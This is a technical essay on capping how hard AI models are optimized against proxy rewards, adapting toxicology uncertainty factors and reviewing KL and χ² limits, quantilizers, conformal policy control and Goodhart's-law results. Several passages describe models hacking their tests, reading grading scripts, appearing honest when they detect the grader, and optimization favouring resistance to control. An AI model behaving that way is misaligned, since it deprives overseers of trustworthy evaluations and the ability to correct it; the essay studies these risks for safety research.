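Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, come closest to deriving such a limit. They use the NOAEL, the highest dose without observed harm, to cap how often an AI system repeats a behaviour such as making paperclips. They treat each repetition as a dose that gives a person a short benefit followed by a weaker but longer-lasting harm. If the repetitions come too fast, the harms add up and outweigh the benefits. The cap applies to a finished system's behaviour, so it does not limit how far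 a developer trains the system on a reward.

Other work sets AI limits in different ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For capabilities that people could misuse, it uses estimates of expected harm. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares people's exposure to AI with exposure to pollution, but cautions that harm probably does not rise steadily with use.

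### Matching the parts

For a proxy reward, the toxicologist's formula becomes

optimization limit = K / (F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × …),

where K is a cautious estimate of the KL divergence at which true quality peaks, and each F covers one gap in the evidence.

| Toxicology | Reward signal | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | KL divergence from the reference policy, within one training method | Equal KL has different effects under different methods |
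| Critical effect | The harm that appears at the lowest KL | Developers test for few harms |
| Point of departure | Lower confidence bound on the KL at the peak | Some harms may begin before quality peaks |
| Animals to people | Gold model to people | Quality may never fall by the gold model's scores |
| Differences among people | Average user to worst-served users | Developers rarely know who is worst served |
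| 90-day study to lifelong exposure | Short tasks to long tasks | Long tasks may allow new exploits |
| Adjustment for body size | Small run to full-size run | Larger models may behave in new ways |
| Missing types of study | Harms nobody has tested | Nobody knows how many there are |

A developer has one advantage over a chemical regulator. The developer chooses how much to optimize against the reward signal and can measure it, while people's exposure to a chemical varies and is often unknown.

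To find K, the developer collects human ratings at several values of n or several checkpoints, fits a curve, and calculates a confidence interval for the peak. In the earlier best-of-n example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at a distance of 2.5, or 6.25 nats when squared. If the standard error of that distance is 0.3, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 2.0, and squaring it gives a K of about 4.0 nats.

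*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers a similar choice for dangerous capabilities. They can compare a threshold with the average estimate of how much a model helps an attacker, or with the upper end of the confidence interval. Using the average would be like using 6.25 nats here, with no allowance for measurement error.

A cruder method would set the limit at the last checkpoint where nobody detected a decline. Like a NOAEL, this would leave the size of the effect undefined, a flaw that the Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* describes. This matters more near a flat peak. In the example, a study that cannot detect declines smaller than 0.1 standard deviations could miss the decline at 10 nats.

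The definition of harm matters even more. Henry and colleagues equate the NOAEL with the dose beyond which the overall effect turns harmful. On the example curve, that dose is 25 nats, where optimization has erased the entire gain. A developer who wants the best model has to start from the curve's peak instead.

For harms other than lower quality, the developer can choose in advance a small increase in the harm, as in the benchmark dose method. For example, K could be the lower bound on the KL at which a coding agent hacks its tests one percentage point more often than the reference policy does.

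### What a margin costs

Suppose a developer divides the KL at the peak by F. The curves use distance, the square root of KL, so the distance falls by √F. Substituting this into the best-of-n curve and dividing by the gain at the peak gives

share of the gain kept = 2/√F − 1/F.

For the reinforcement learning curve, the same steps give

share of the gain kept = (1 + ½ log F) / √F.

The coefficients α and β cancel, so a given factor reduces the gain by the same share for every proxy that follows the curve. The last column below shows the result of applying each factor to the example that peaks at 6.25 nats.

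| F | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Search allowed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | Best-of-1,400 |
| 2 | 91% | 95% | Best-of-61 |
| 3 | 82% | 89% | Best-of-20 |
| 10 | 53% | 68% | Best-of-4 |
| 30 | 33% | 49% | Best-of-2 |
| 100 | 19% | 33% | None |

Small factors reduce the gain only slightly because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. A factor of 100, the usual starting point in toxicology, would rule out best-of-n in this example, because the limit would be 0.06 nats and even best-of-2 uses 0.19. The reinforcement learning figures are less reliable for large factors, because the formula from Gao and colleagues does not hold close to the reference policy and may overstate the remaining gain there.

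The size of a factor also depends on the unit. Dividing KL by 10 reduces best-of-1,400 sampling to best-of-4, which uses 350 times fewer samples. In a reinforcement learning run without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so dividing KL by 10 divides the number of steps by only about 3. A developer who reports "a tenfold margin" therefore needs to state which quantity was divided by ten.

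Optimizing past the peak loses more of the gain than stopping short of it by the same factor. Under best-of-n, stopping at half the KL at the peak loses 9% of the gain, and going to twice that KL loses 17%. The whole gain disappears at 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, and beyond those points the model is worse than it was before optimization.

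This difference justifies some margin, but not a large one if lower quality is the only concern. Suppose a developer estimates the peak at 6.25 nats, but the true peak is equally likely to be there (β = 0.2) or at a quarter of that (β = 0.4). Setting the limit at 6.25 nats gives an average gain of 0.63 standard deviations of the quality score. Dividing that limit by 10 gives slightly less, 0.60. Dividing it by 2.25 gives the highest average, 0.83, and keeps 89% of the achievable gain in either case.

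A factor of 10 or more needs a worse harm to justify it, such as a model learning to deceive whoever grades it. The developer would then give up quality to prevent a harm that the quality curve doesn't measure. But dividing by such a factor prevents the harm only if the harm doesn't occur below some threshold. A trait that correlates with reward starts to spread at the first update, so a lower limit may slow its spread without preventing it. Regulators face the same problem with carcinogens, and they respond by stating how much risk they will accept.

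### Evidence for each factor

Existing research only roughly indicates how large the factors should be. For the gap between a gold model and people, the factor would be the KL at which the gold model's scores peak, divided by the KL at which people's scores peak. The best evidence comes from AlpacaFarm, but GPT-4's labels produced no peak within the tested range, so the experiment sets no upper limit on that ratio.

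A limit that maximizes average quality can still leave some users worse off. Suppose 90% of prompts follow the example curve, while for the other 10% quality falls off four times as fast (β = 0.8). If the answers to both groups move equally far from the reference policy, average quality peaks at 3.7 nats. At that point, answers to the smaller group are about one standard deviation worse than with no optimization. Quality for that group peaks at 0.39 nats, so a developer would have to divide the 3.7-nat limit by 9.5 to maximize it, or by 2.4 to avoid making the group worse off.

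EPA calls this kind of gap variability and distinguishes it from uncertainty, which more data can reduce. More data can only make the description of variability more accurate. However, a developer who knows which users are worst served can measure the peak for that group directly and drop the factor.

Part of the gap between short and long tasks can be calculated. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 3 nats for a 300-token answer but 300 nats for an agent that writes 30,000 tokens. A developer should convert between per-token and per-task limits before applying any factor. The rest of the gap is harder to estimate. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, but did not test this.

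The evidence on small versus full-size runs is mixed. Gao's smaller and larger policies peaked at almost the same KL, which suggests a factor of about 1. In Raychev's experiment with reasoning judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy took about 2.5 times as many steps to peak as the 8-billion one. That would be a factor of about 6 in KL if KL grew with the square of the steps, but nobody has checked whether it did in those runs.

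Untested harms are the hardest to cover with a number. EPA's factor for missing studies has some empirical support, because Dourson and colleagues compared the NOAELs from different kinds of studies on the same chemicals. Nobody has made a similar comparison of tests on AI models.

When a developer multiplies several guessed factors, small changes to each one can change the limit a lot. If K = 4.0 nats and three gaps remain, dividing by 2 for each gap gives a limit of 0.5 nats, which allows best-of-3. Dividing by 3 for each gives 0.15 nats, which rules out best-of-2. The choice between 2 and 3 therefore determines whether the developer can use the proxy at all, and no existing data show which factor is right.

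If the evidence has enough large gaps, a developer may have too little data to derive any limit, as EPA's panel concluded for some chemicals. A developer is in much the same position if it has measured quality only with a gold model, on short tasks, in a small run and averaged over all users, and has not tested for other harms.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions." Its example is a 2025 executive order that told the US nuclear regulator, without citing supporting evidence, to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation adds some cancer risk. Default factors for AI training would be equally open to pressure, particularly while nobody can check them.

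### Where the analogy strains

Setting a pollutant's limit too low usually does no harm to health. Too tight a limit on training, however, can prevent useful changes to the model, including ones that make it safer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a way to train models so that their safe behaviour survives later fine-tuning. Up to a threshold, models that moved further from the reference policy during this training scored higher on safety after the later fine-tuning, so a very tight KL limit would have made them less safe. In this respect a reward signal is more like a vitamin than a pollutant, and a developer may need to set a minimum as well as a maximum.

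KL may also be the wrong measure of dose for rare harms. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan with learned rewards, cites a proof by Huang and colleagues that penalizing another measure, the χ² divergence, gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. For a new model p and a reference policy q, it is

χ² = Σ p(y)² / q(y) − 1,

or the new model's average likelihood ratio minus 1. It is useful because of a standard inequality:

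change in the proxy's average error ≤ √(χ² × variance of the error under q).

The developer can estimate the variance before optimizing anything, by checking the proxy on outputs from the reference policy.

Suppose optimization raises the probability of a failure from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, about an eighth of the value for best-of-4, but the χ² divergence is about 100, compared with about 1.3 for best-of-4. A limit on χ² would therefore catch a change that a limit on KL would probably miss. But χ² is difficult to estimate after reinforcement learning, because a few outputs that rarely appear in a sample can account for most of it.

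A chemical also stays the same from one study to the next. According to the essay on forever chemicals, AI models keep multiplying, and small adjustments can change how safe they are, so a factor that developers calibrated on last year's models may not suit this year's.

The most serious difference is that a model can respond to the test. When o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, its dishonesty seemed to shrink with more training, which would leave a developer no point of departure to divide by an uncertainty factor. Tests of TGN1412 in monkeys also missed the harm, but the monkeys were not adapting to the experiment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing." A larger uncertainty factor cannot correct for this, so a developer needs tests in which the model cannot tell what the grader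 rewards or is wrong about it.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

At least one AI developer has published a numeric safety buffer, though for dangerous capabilities rather than proxy rewards. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, including during training. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model's performance would have required without improvements in training methods. Anthropic also aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

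Anthropic explained that it might otherwise overshoot. Testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a thorough evaluation can take a long time. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering one test and have four times the effective compute by the next. It would then be at two-thirds of the dangerous level, with room to grow by another factor of 1.5 during the evaluation.

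So the sixfold figure came from the testing schedule, whereas a toxicologist's factor allows for the difference between test results and effects on people. The 2023 policy said higher risk levels might call for tests at every doubling or a larger buffer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the sixfold buffer after about a year, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold trigger for thorough testing. In place of the buffer, the company promised informal forecasts of how further training would change the results. It also lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams less time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

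The 2026 policy is even less numerical. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also plans to report on its overall risk every three to six months.

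For a proxy reward, a developer can still use the part of the buffer that covers the delay between tests, because it needs no data from past cases. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, testing each time the step count rises by 22% limits KL growth between tests to a factor of 1.5. A margin of 1.5 would cover that delay, but not errors in the tests themselves, which Anthropic found it could not estimate.

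### How to calibrate a factor

Toxicologists check their default factors by comparing pairs of studies on the same chemical, and developers could do the same with training runs. To calibrate the factor for extrapolating from a gold model to people, they would have the gold model and people score the same checkpoints, find the KL at which each set of scores peaks, and record the ratio. After enough runs, they could choose a factor large enough to cover the ratios from, say, 95% of them.

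This takes more runs than anyone has published. A developer needs 59 independent runs to be 95% confident that the largest observed ratio exceeds the true 95th percentile. With ten runs, the confidence is only 40%. At AlpacaFarm's prices, human ratings of ten checkpoints in each of 59 runs would cost about $140,000, excluding training. Telling neighbouring checkpoints apart near a flat peak would take more ratings.

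The runs would also have to resemble the ones developers apply the factor to. Fifty-nine runs with one model family and one reward model provide little evidence about another company's coding agent. Developers could pool results across companies, and they already do many small runs to find good training settings. Calibrating the factor from small runs to full-size ones would take longer, because each ratio requires an expensive full-size run that continues past its peak.

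To calibrate a factor for untested harms, developers could look back at models they tested thoroughly. They would work out what limit the first few tests would have given, then see how far each additional test lowered it. The factor would only cover kinds of harm that somebody eventually thought to test.

Until such data exist, developers could at least show which of their factors were measured. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* separates its own inputs into those with outside evidence and provisional estimates that still need expert judgment. A limit of 0.5 nats deserves less trust if its three factors of 2 were guessed than if they were measured.

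Developers could also report a margin of exposure without setting a limit. Here, the margin is the ratio of K to the KL they used. EFSA's *Margin of Exposure* describes this approach for substances when there is evidence of harm but not enough to confirm a safe amount. If K is 4.0 nats and the released model is 1.6 nats from its reference policy, the margin is 2.5. The model would still be below the true peak if that peak were at half of K (2.0 nats), but not if it were at a quarter of K (1.0 nat).

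## Can a limit be calculated from a stated tolerance for harm?

A developer without calibrated uncertainty factors can work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept, as regulators do for carcinogens. It states a tolerance, such as one harmful output in 10,000, and calculates the most optimization that would keep the model within it. The developer needs to know how often the reference policy causes the harm and by what factor optimization could increase that rate. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, because no formula can supply it.

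### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple method of this kind, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, each output in the top 1% becomes 100 times likelier and every other output becomes impossible. No event can therefore become more than 1/q times likelier. If the reference policy causes a harm with probability h₀ and the developer tolerates a probability of α, it needs

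q ≥ h₀ / α.

For a base rate of one in a million and a tolerance of one in ten thousand, q must be at least 0.01. This holds however bad the proxy is, even if it gives every harmful output a top score. When harms differ in size, the expected cost is still at most 1/q times the reference policy's, as long as no cost is negative. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among the strategies that guarantee this bound.

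To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01, a developer can draw 1,000 outputs and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random. Best-of-100 needs a tenth of the samples and has the same cap, since neither method multiplies any output's probability by more than 100. The quantilizer's choices score slightly higher, averaging the 99.5th percentile of proxy reward compared with the 99th for best-of-100.

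The cap restricts useful outputs as much as harmful ones. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. The method therefore suits tasks at which the reference policy already succeeds fairly often.

The developer must know h₀ or an upper bound on it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the method needs a reference distribution one can sample many times without getting a bad output, and that nobody knows how to write one down. A model trained to imitate people is a natural substitute, but the developer must then measure how often it causes harm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million outputs with no harm among them, and a reliable way to recognize harm.

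### How much more a KL limit allows

A KL limit gives a far weaker guarantee. To find the worst case, divide all outputs into harmful and harmless ones, and let h be the probability of harm after optimization. For a given h, KL is smallest if optimization multiplies the probability of every harmful output by one factor and that of every harmless output by another. It then equals

KL = h · log(h/h₀) + (1 − h) · log((1 − h)/(1 − h₀)).

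If h₀ is one in a million, solving for h gives about 10% at 1 nat and about 76% at 10 nats. At 1 nat, harm becomes about 100,000 times more likely. Each harmful output then contributes about 11.5 nats, but KL is an average over the new model's outputs, and only about a tenth of those are harmful.

Optimizing a proxy that gives the harmful outputs low rewards would never lead a model to this worst case, but developers set limits partly because they don't know which outputs their proxy rewards too highly.

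The χ² divergence counts roughly the likelihood ratio itself where KL counts its logarithm. Grouping the outputs in the same way gives

h ≤ h₀ + √(χ² · h₀ · (1 − h₀)).

The table applies each kind of limit to the one-in-a-million harm. The middle columns use the tightest value that still permits best-of-100.

| Limit | Tightest value that permits best-of-100 | Worst-case probability of harm at that value | Value that keeps harm below one in 10,000 |
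|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 31% | 0.00036 nats |
| χ² divergence | 49 | 0.7% | 0.0098 |
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 100 |

Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats and a χ² divergence of 0.33. A developer that relied on KL or χ² alone to guarantee this tolerance would have to forbid best-of-2, even though it can at most double the harm. For rare harms, the likelihood ratio is the right quantity to cap. Reinforcement learning does not cap it, so the developer has to impose the cap on the finished model.

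### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this and also calculate the cap from data. The developer starts with a safe policy, whose average harm it already accepts, and a new model optimized in any way it likes. The capped model gives each output y a probability proportional to

min( new(y), β · safe(y) ),

where new(y) and safe(y) are the output's probabilities under the two models. A small β nearly reproduces the safe policy and a large one nearly reproduces the new model. To sample from the capped model, the developer draws an output from the new model, keeps it with probability min(1, β · safe(y)/new(y)), and otherwise draws again. Redrawing raises the probability of everything the method keeps, so the true cap is somewhat above β. If the method rejects half of all draws, an output can become up to 2β times likelier.

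The algorithm chooses β as follows.

1. The developer collects outputs from the safe policy and records the harm ℓ in each, from 0 up to a known maximum B.
2. It states the average harm α that it will tolerate.
3. For the smallest β on a list of candidates, it gives each recorded output a weight w, the number of times likelier the capped model would be to produce it.
4. It calculates

 estimated harm = (Σ w·ℓ + w_max · B) / (Σ w + w_max).

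5. If the estimate is at most α, it moves to the next larger β. At the first β that fails, it stops and uses the one before.

The term w_max · B accounts for the next output, which nobody has seen yet, by assuming that it has the largest weight and causes the greatest possible harm. It also matters that the method searches upwards through values of β, because a developer that estimated the harm at every β and chose the largest one with acceptable estimated harm would tend to pick a value whose harm it had underestimated.

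Prinster and colleagues prove that the capped model's average harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if a different example replaced one in the data. For a tolerance of 20%, an ε of 1% hardly matters. For a tolerance of one in 10,000 and B = 1, the same ε raises the guaranteed bound to about 1%, a hundred times the tolerance. The proof also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when the data come from several rounds of optimization, so the researchers approximate them.

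They report three main experiments. In the first, a related method set a confidence threshold for filtering claims out of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. On average over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment tuned a filter, so it did not test the cap on the likelihood ratio.

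In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which examples to use for training regression models, subject to an artificial constraint. On all three datasets (robot arm movement, airfoil noise and health care use), the method held violations to the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell. In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the problem. With tolerances above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

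These results support the method for failures that are common and easy to check. Tolerances of 20% and 60% are thousands of times larger than one in 10,000, and the researchers did not test the cap on a large language model or a severe harm.

The method's assumptions are also hard to meet for the harms that worry developers most. The safe policy must be safe, and the developer must be able to recognize the harm in each recorded output. The environment must also stay the same, so the developer has to recalibrate if users start to send different kinds of prompts. A model that behaves well because it predicts that its outputs will be graded would violate this assumption once that prediction changed. The developer also has to run both models on every candidate output to calculate the ratio.

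Finally, the guarantee is an average over prompts. With a tolerance of 1%, all the harm could fall on one prompt in a hundred. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) studies a stricter standard for deciding who should receive a treatment. If a treatment helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount, it improves the average outcome but may still be unacceptable. The paper's method caps the probability that it treats someone who would have been better off untreated. It has to estimate this probability indirectly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. An AI developer can run the old and new models on the same prompt, so it could directly count how often the new answer is worse.

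### Stopping when the proxy may be misleading

Other methods start from a bound on the proxy's error instead of a tolerated probability of harm. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and a reward is a direction in which the point can move. The developer must supply an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

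At first, training moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction. It then reaches the edge of what any policy can do and has to turn, so each unit of movement earns less proxy reward. The rule is to stop when

proxy reward gained per unit of movement < sin θ × the gain from moving straight along the proxy.

If the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, a training path that has turned by an angle φ from the proxy may be up to φ + θ from the true reward. The true reward is sure to keep rising only while that sum is below 90°, or equivalently while cos φ > sin θ. For θ = 30°, training should stop once a step earns less than half the proxy reward of an equally long step in the best direction.

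Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, where they knew the true reward. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward from using it ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. In the other experiments, true reward never fell this way, so stopping early could only reduce it.

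The guarantee depends entirely on the angle θ. A developer that overestimates θ loses reward, and one that underestimates it can get an outcome as bad as with no rule. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the data behind the proxy or from expert judgments of true quality. For a language model, even setting up the coordinates for measuring the angle would be a problem, because the possible situations include every partial text the model could write.

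Khalaf and colleagues tune best-of-n with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm looks for the n at which expected quality stops rising, where

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

and Q(u) is again the average true quality at proxy rank u, from 0 to 1. Since the curve can turn more than once, the equation may have several solutions, and it is safer to calculate the whole curve.

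They also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random, favoring high scores. In one test, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, the softer version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, provided the strength of its preference for high scores was well chosen.

HedgeTune finds the peak of average quality and takes no tolerance for harm, but a developer could use the same kind of data to enforce one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the outputs in the top 1% of the proxy's ranking are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The chance that best-of-n picks from the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so the probability of harm is

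0.001 + 0.019 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

To keep this at or below 1%, n can be at most 63.

### A check inside a robot's planner

*Goodhart in the Planner* measures the proxy's error on the outputs being selected. At each step, the robot's planner simulates 256 variations on what a cloned policy, trained to imitate demonstrations, would do next. A learned reward scores the variations, and the planner carries out the first action of their weighted average. Lowering the temperature λ makes the weights favour high scores more strongly, so the planner optimizes the reward harder.

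Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the variations. By the inequality that bounds the proxy's error with χ², the true gain from searching is at least the gain in score minus σ√χ². For weights that rise in a straight line with the score and stop at zero, this guaranteed gain is largest when

λ√χ² = σ.

The planner can calculate the left side from its own weights. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no amount of search guarantees a gain, and the planner should not search.

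To estimate σ, someone picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. If the scorer's ordering matches theirs in a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation between score and true quality is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and σ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). With 75% agreement, σ is 71% of that standard deviation. With 50% agreement, σ equals that standard deviation, and the search stops.

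A drawer-opening task shows why testing a scorer on held-out comparisons is not enough. A scorer trained on 300 comparisons from one person agreed with 97% of held-out ones, but searching hard for high scores never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The cloned policy opened it in all ten of its runs. Another scorer, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, had 88% held-out accuracy, but its scores had a correlation of 0.07 with true quality on the planner's proposals.

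With σ calibrated from the true reward, the planner succeeded in all 50 runs on each of two tasks, the drawer and one other. Its return was 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's, so the robot would have done better without searching. On a task where search did help, the check made the planner too cautious.

The planner opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs when the 100 rankings came from the person who had labelled the scorer's training data, and in all 10 when they came from the other person. Calibration cannot detect a mistake that the evaluator shares with the proxy, so a developer should get its calibration data from someone who did not help train the reward model.

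### Harms too rare to appear in the data

Conformal policy control estimates some harm even when none of the recorded outputs is harmful. With n harmless outputs, equal weights and B = 1, the estimate is 1/(n + 1), so a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 outputs before the method allows even the safe policy's own behaviour. If the largest weight is 100 and the others average 1, the same tolerance requires about a million outputs. With less data, the method chooses a smaller cap or falls back on the safe policy.

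A developer would need roughly the same number of outputs to see one case of the one-in-a-million harm in the quantilizer example. The conformal method removes the need to guess a base rate, but the developer still needs enough outputs to reveal one.

HedgeTune can miss a rare harm without warning. If the proxy is wrong only about the top 0.1% of outputs, a calibration sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Quality would then appear to keep rising as n increases, and the developer would set n too high.

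The planner's check has a similar weakness. A scoring error of 1,000 points on one output in a million adds 1 to the variance, as much as a one-point error on every output, half upwards and half downwards. But the check's 100 pairs contain 200 outputs, so they have about a 0.02% chance of including such an error. If extreme errors are common enough to make the variance infinite, the bound provides no guarantee.

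Karwowski's rule requires the developer to allow for rare harms when setting θ. If the true reward includes an enormous penalty for a disaster and the proxy omits that penalty, the angle between the two rewards approaches 90° and sin θ approaches 1, so the rule stops training almost immediately.

A developer could instead set its tolerance for a more common warning sign, such as an agent's attempts to read the script that grades it. This reduces the data needed to a practical amount, but the developer then has to assume how often the warning sign leads to the harm and whether training changes that rate.

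### Harms that build up over many steps

A limit applied to each step separately can fail to prevent harm that takes several steps. Suppose an agent causes harm only if it takes three particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each with probability 1%, so it completes the sequence with probability one in a million. If the developer applies a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to each step separately, and the harmful action scores highest on the proxy each time, the agent takes all three with certainty. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

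The developer can apply the cap to whole tasks instead. To keep a full task's likelihood ratio below 100 by capping each action, it could let each action become at most 4.6 times more likely in a three-step task, but only about 5% more likely in a 100-step task. Capping the whole task directly is less restrictive, because a few steps can use most of the allowance, but it is impractical for long outputs. A model that has moved 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats from the reference policy over 1,000 tokens, so a typical output is about 22,000 times more likely than before. With β = 100, conformal policy control would keep such an output about once in 220 draws. For an agent that writes 30,000 tokens, it would reject practically everything.

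The risk of harm also accumulates with repeated use. If each task independently carries a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 10,000 tasks is 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the risk per task would have to be about one in a million. In the quantilizer example, the reference policy already has that risk, so q would have to be 1, which means no optimization. A tolerance is therefore incomplete until the developer says whether it applies to an output, a task or the whole period of use.

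Some harms accumulate over many steps, none of which looks harmful on its own. A coding agent may make a program slightly harder to maintain with every change, and a reviewer who checks each change separately may find nothing wrong. Calibration data made up of single changes would then show no harm. The developer would have to record and judge whole projects instead, and it would have far fewer projects than changes.

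## What if the point of failure cannot be found in advance?

Uncertainty factors and stated tolerances both depend on data about how a proxy fails. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can work out in advance where optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers need a limit anyway.

### From imperfect training to a limit

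Maier and colleagues first argue that, in practice, a trained model would not exactly maximize even a perfectly written objective. They call the common belief that a trained model maximizes its reward the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It holds only if three errors are all zero, and in practice none of them is. Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every function. Estimation error arises because developers train on a sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimization error arises because training ends before it finds the best parameters.

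Developers also cannot write a perfect objective. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and differ between cultures, and experiments show that even one person's choices are often inconsistent. A reward model trained on those choices adds errors of its own.

The next premise concerns how large the proxy's errors can get. If very large errors are common enough, hard optimization mostly selects for error. Maier and colleagues say a developer would need a mathematical description of true quality to know whether they are that common, and nobody has one. They think large errors are likely, because a proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and errors can grow in any of them. They therefore consider it plausible that, by default, true quality falls as optimization continues.

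Overshooting could be worse than releasing a bad product because the developer could lose control of the model. An agent can pursue almost any objective better if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from changing it. Maier and colleagues argue that optimization therefore favours resistance to control. A developer who lost control of a model could not simply go back to an earlier checkpoint.

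They suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so it cannot be optimized past a certain point, but they don't propose a number for either.

The first premise matters less than it seems to, because the argument depends mainly on how the errors are distributed. Approximation and optimization errors leave a model less optimized for its proxy, and both of the proposed remedies work by increasing them. Estimation error is more dangerous because it acts like a flaw in the proxy, but some flaws are harmless. In Wahi's example, a proxy overstates the quality of every output by the same amount and still ranks them all correctly.

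### How large errors change the result of selection

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an independent error. In this model, the result of keeping a smaller and smaller top fraction of outputs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If quality has a maximum and the error follows an exponential distribution, average quality rises with selection and then levels off. Further selection has no effect, a case El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs shrinks very slowly towards zero. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality, that correlation can turn negative and further selection does harm, which they call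 strong Goodhart.

They also give rough rules for how small a fraction of candidates a developer can keep. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and quality before selection, and let ε² = 1/ρ² − 1, the variance of the error divided by the variance of quality. With thick-tailed errors, the developer should not keep a smaller fraction than about ε. With normal errors, the correlation does not weaken much until the fraction falls to about e^(−1/(2ε²)).

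| Correlation before selection | Smallest fraction, thick-tailed error | Smallest fraction, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About half | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | One in 50 billion |

With a correlation of 0.99, a developer could therefore justify a limit of roughly best-of-7 or best-of-50-billion, depending on the tail. Ordinary validation data contain very few of the outputs needed to tell which limit is right.

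Independent errors are also a relatively mild case. Higher quality always helps an output reach a given score, so the selected outputs cannot be worse on average than the unselected ones. Selection can leave a developer worse off than at the start only if the error depends on quality.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this situation. In one of their examples, the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors, as when a fake looks more impressive than honest work. Quality averages 1 before selection and cannot go below 0. Among outputs with a proxy score above m, for large m, it averages about

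(η/m)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. Quality falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner. This complicates the summary by Maier and colleagues, in which thicker tails make matters worse.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the fraction of outputs selected. In this example, the fraction scoring above m is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so the top 1% has an average quality of about 0.01 whatever the value of b. Quality falls because of the link between error and quality, and the tail only determines the score at which the fall appears.

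Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a benign case, in which quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error. Average quality then keeps rising even as the correlation between quality and the proxy among the top outputs approaches zero. A developer who sees that correlation disappear therefore cannot conclude that further optimization is doing harm.

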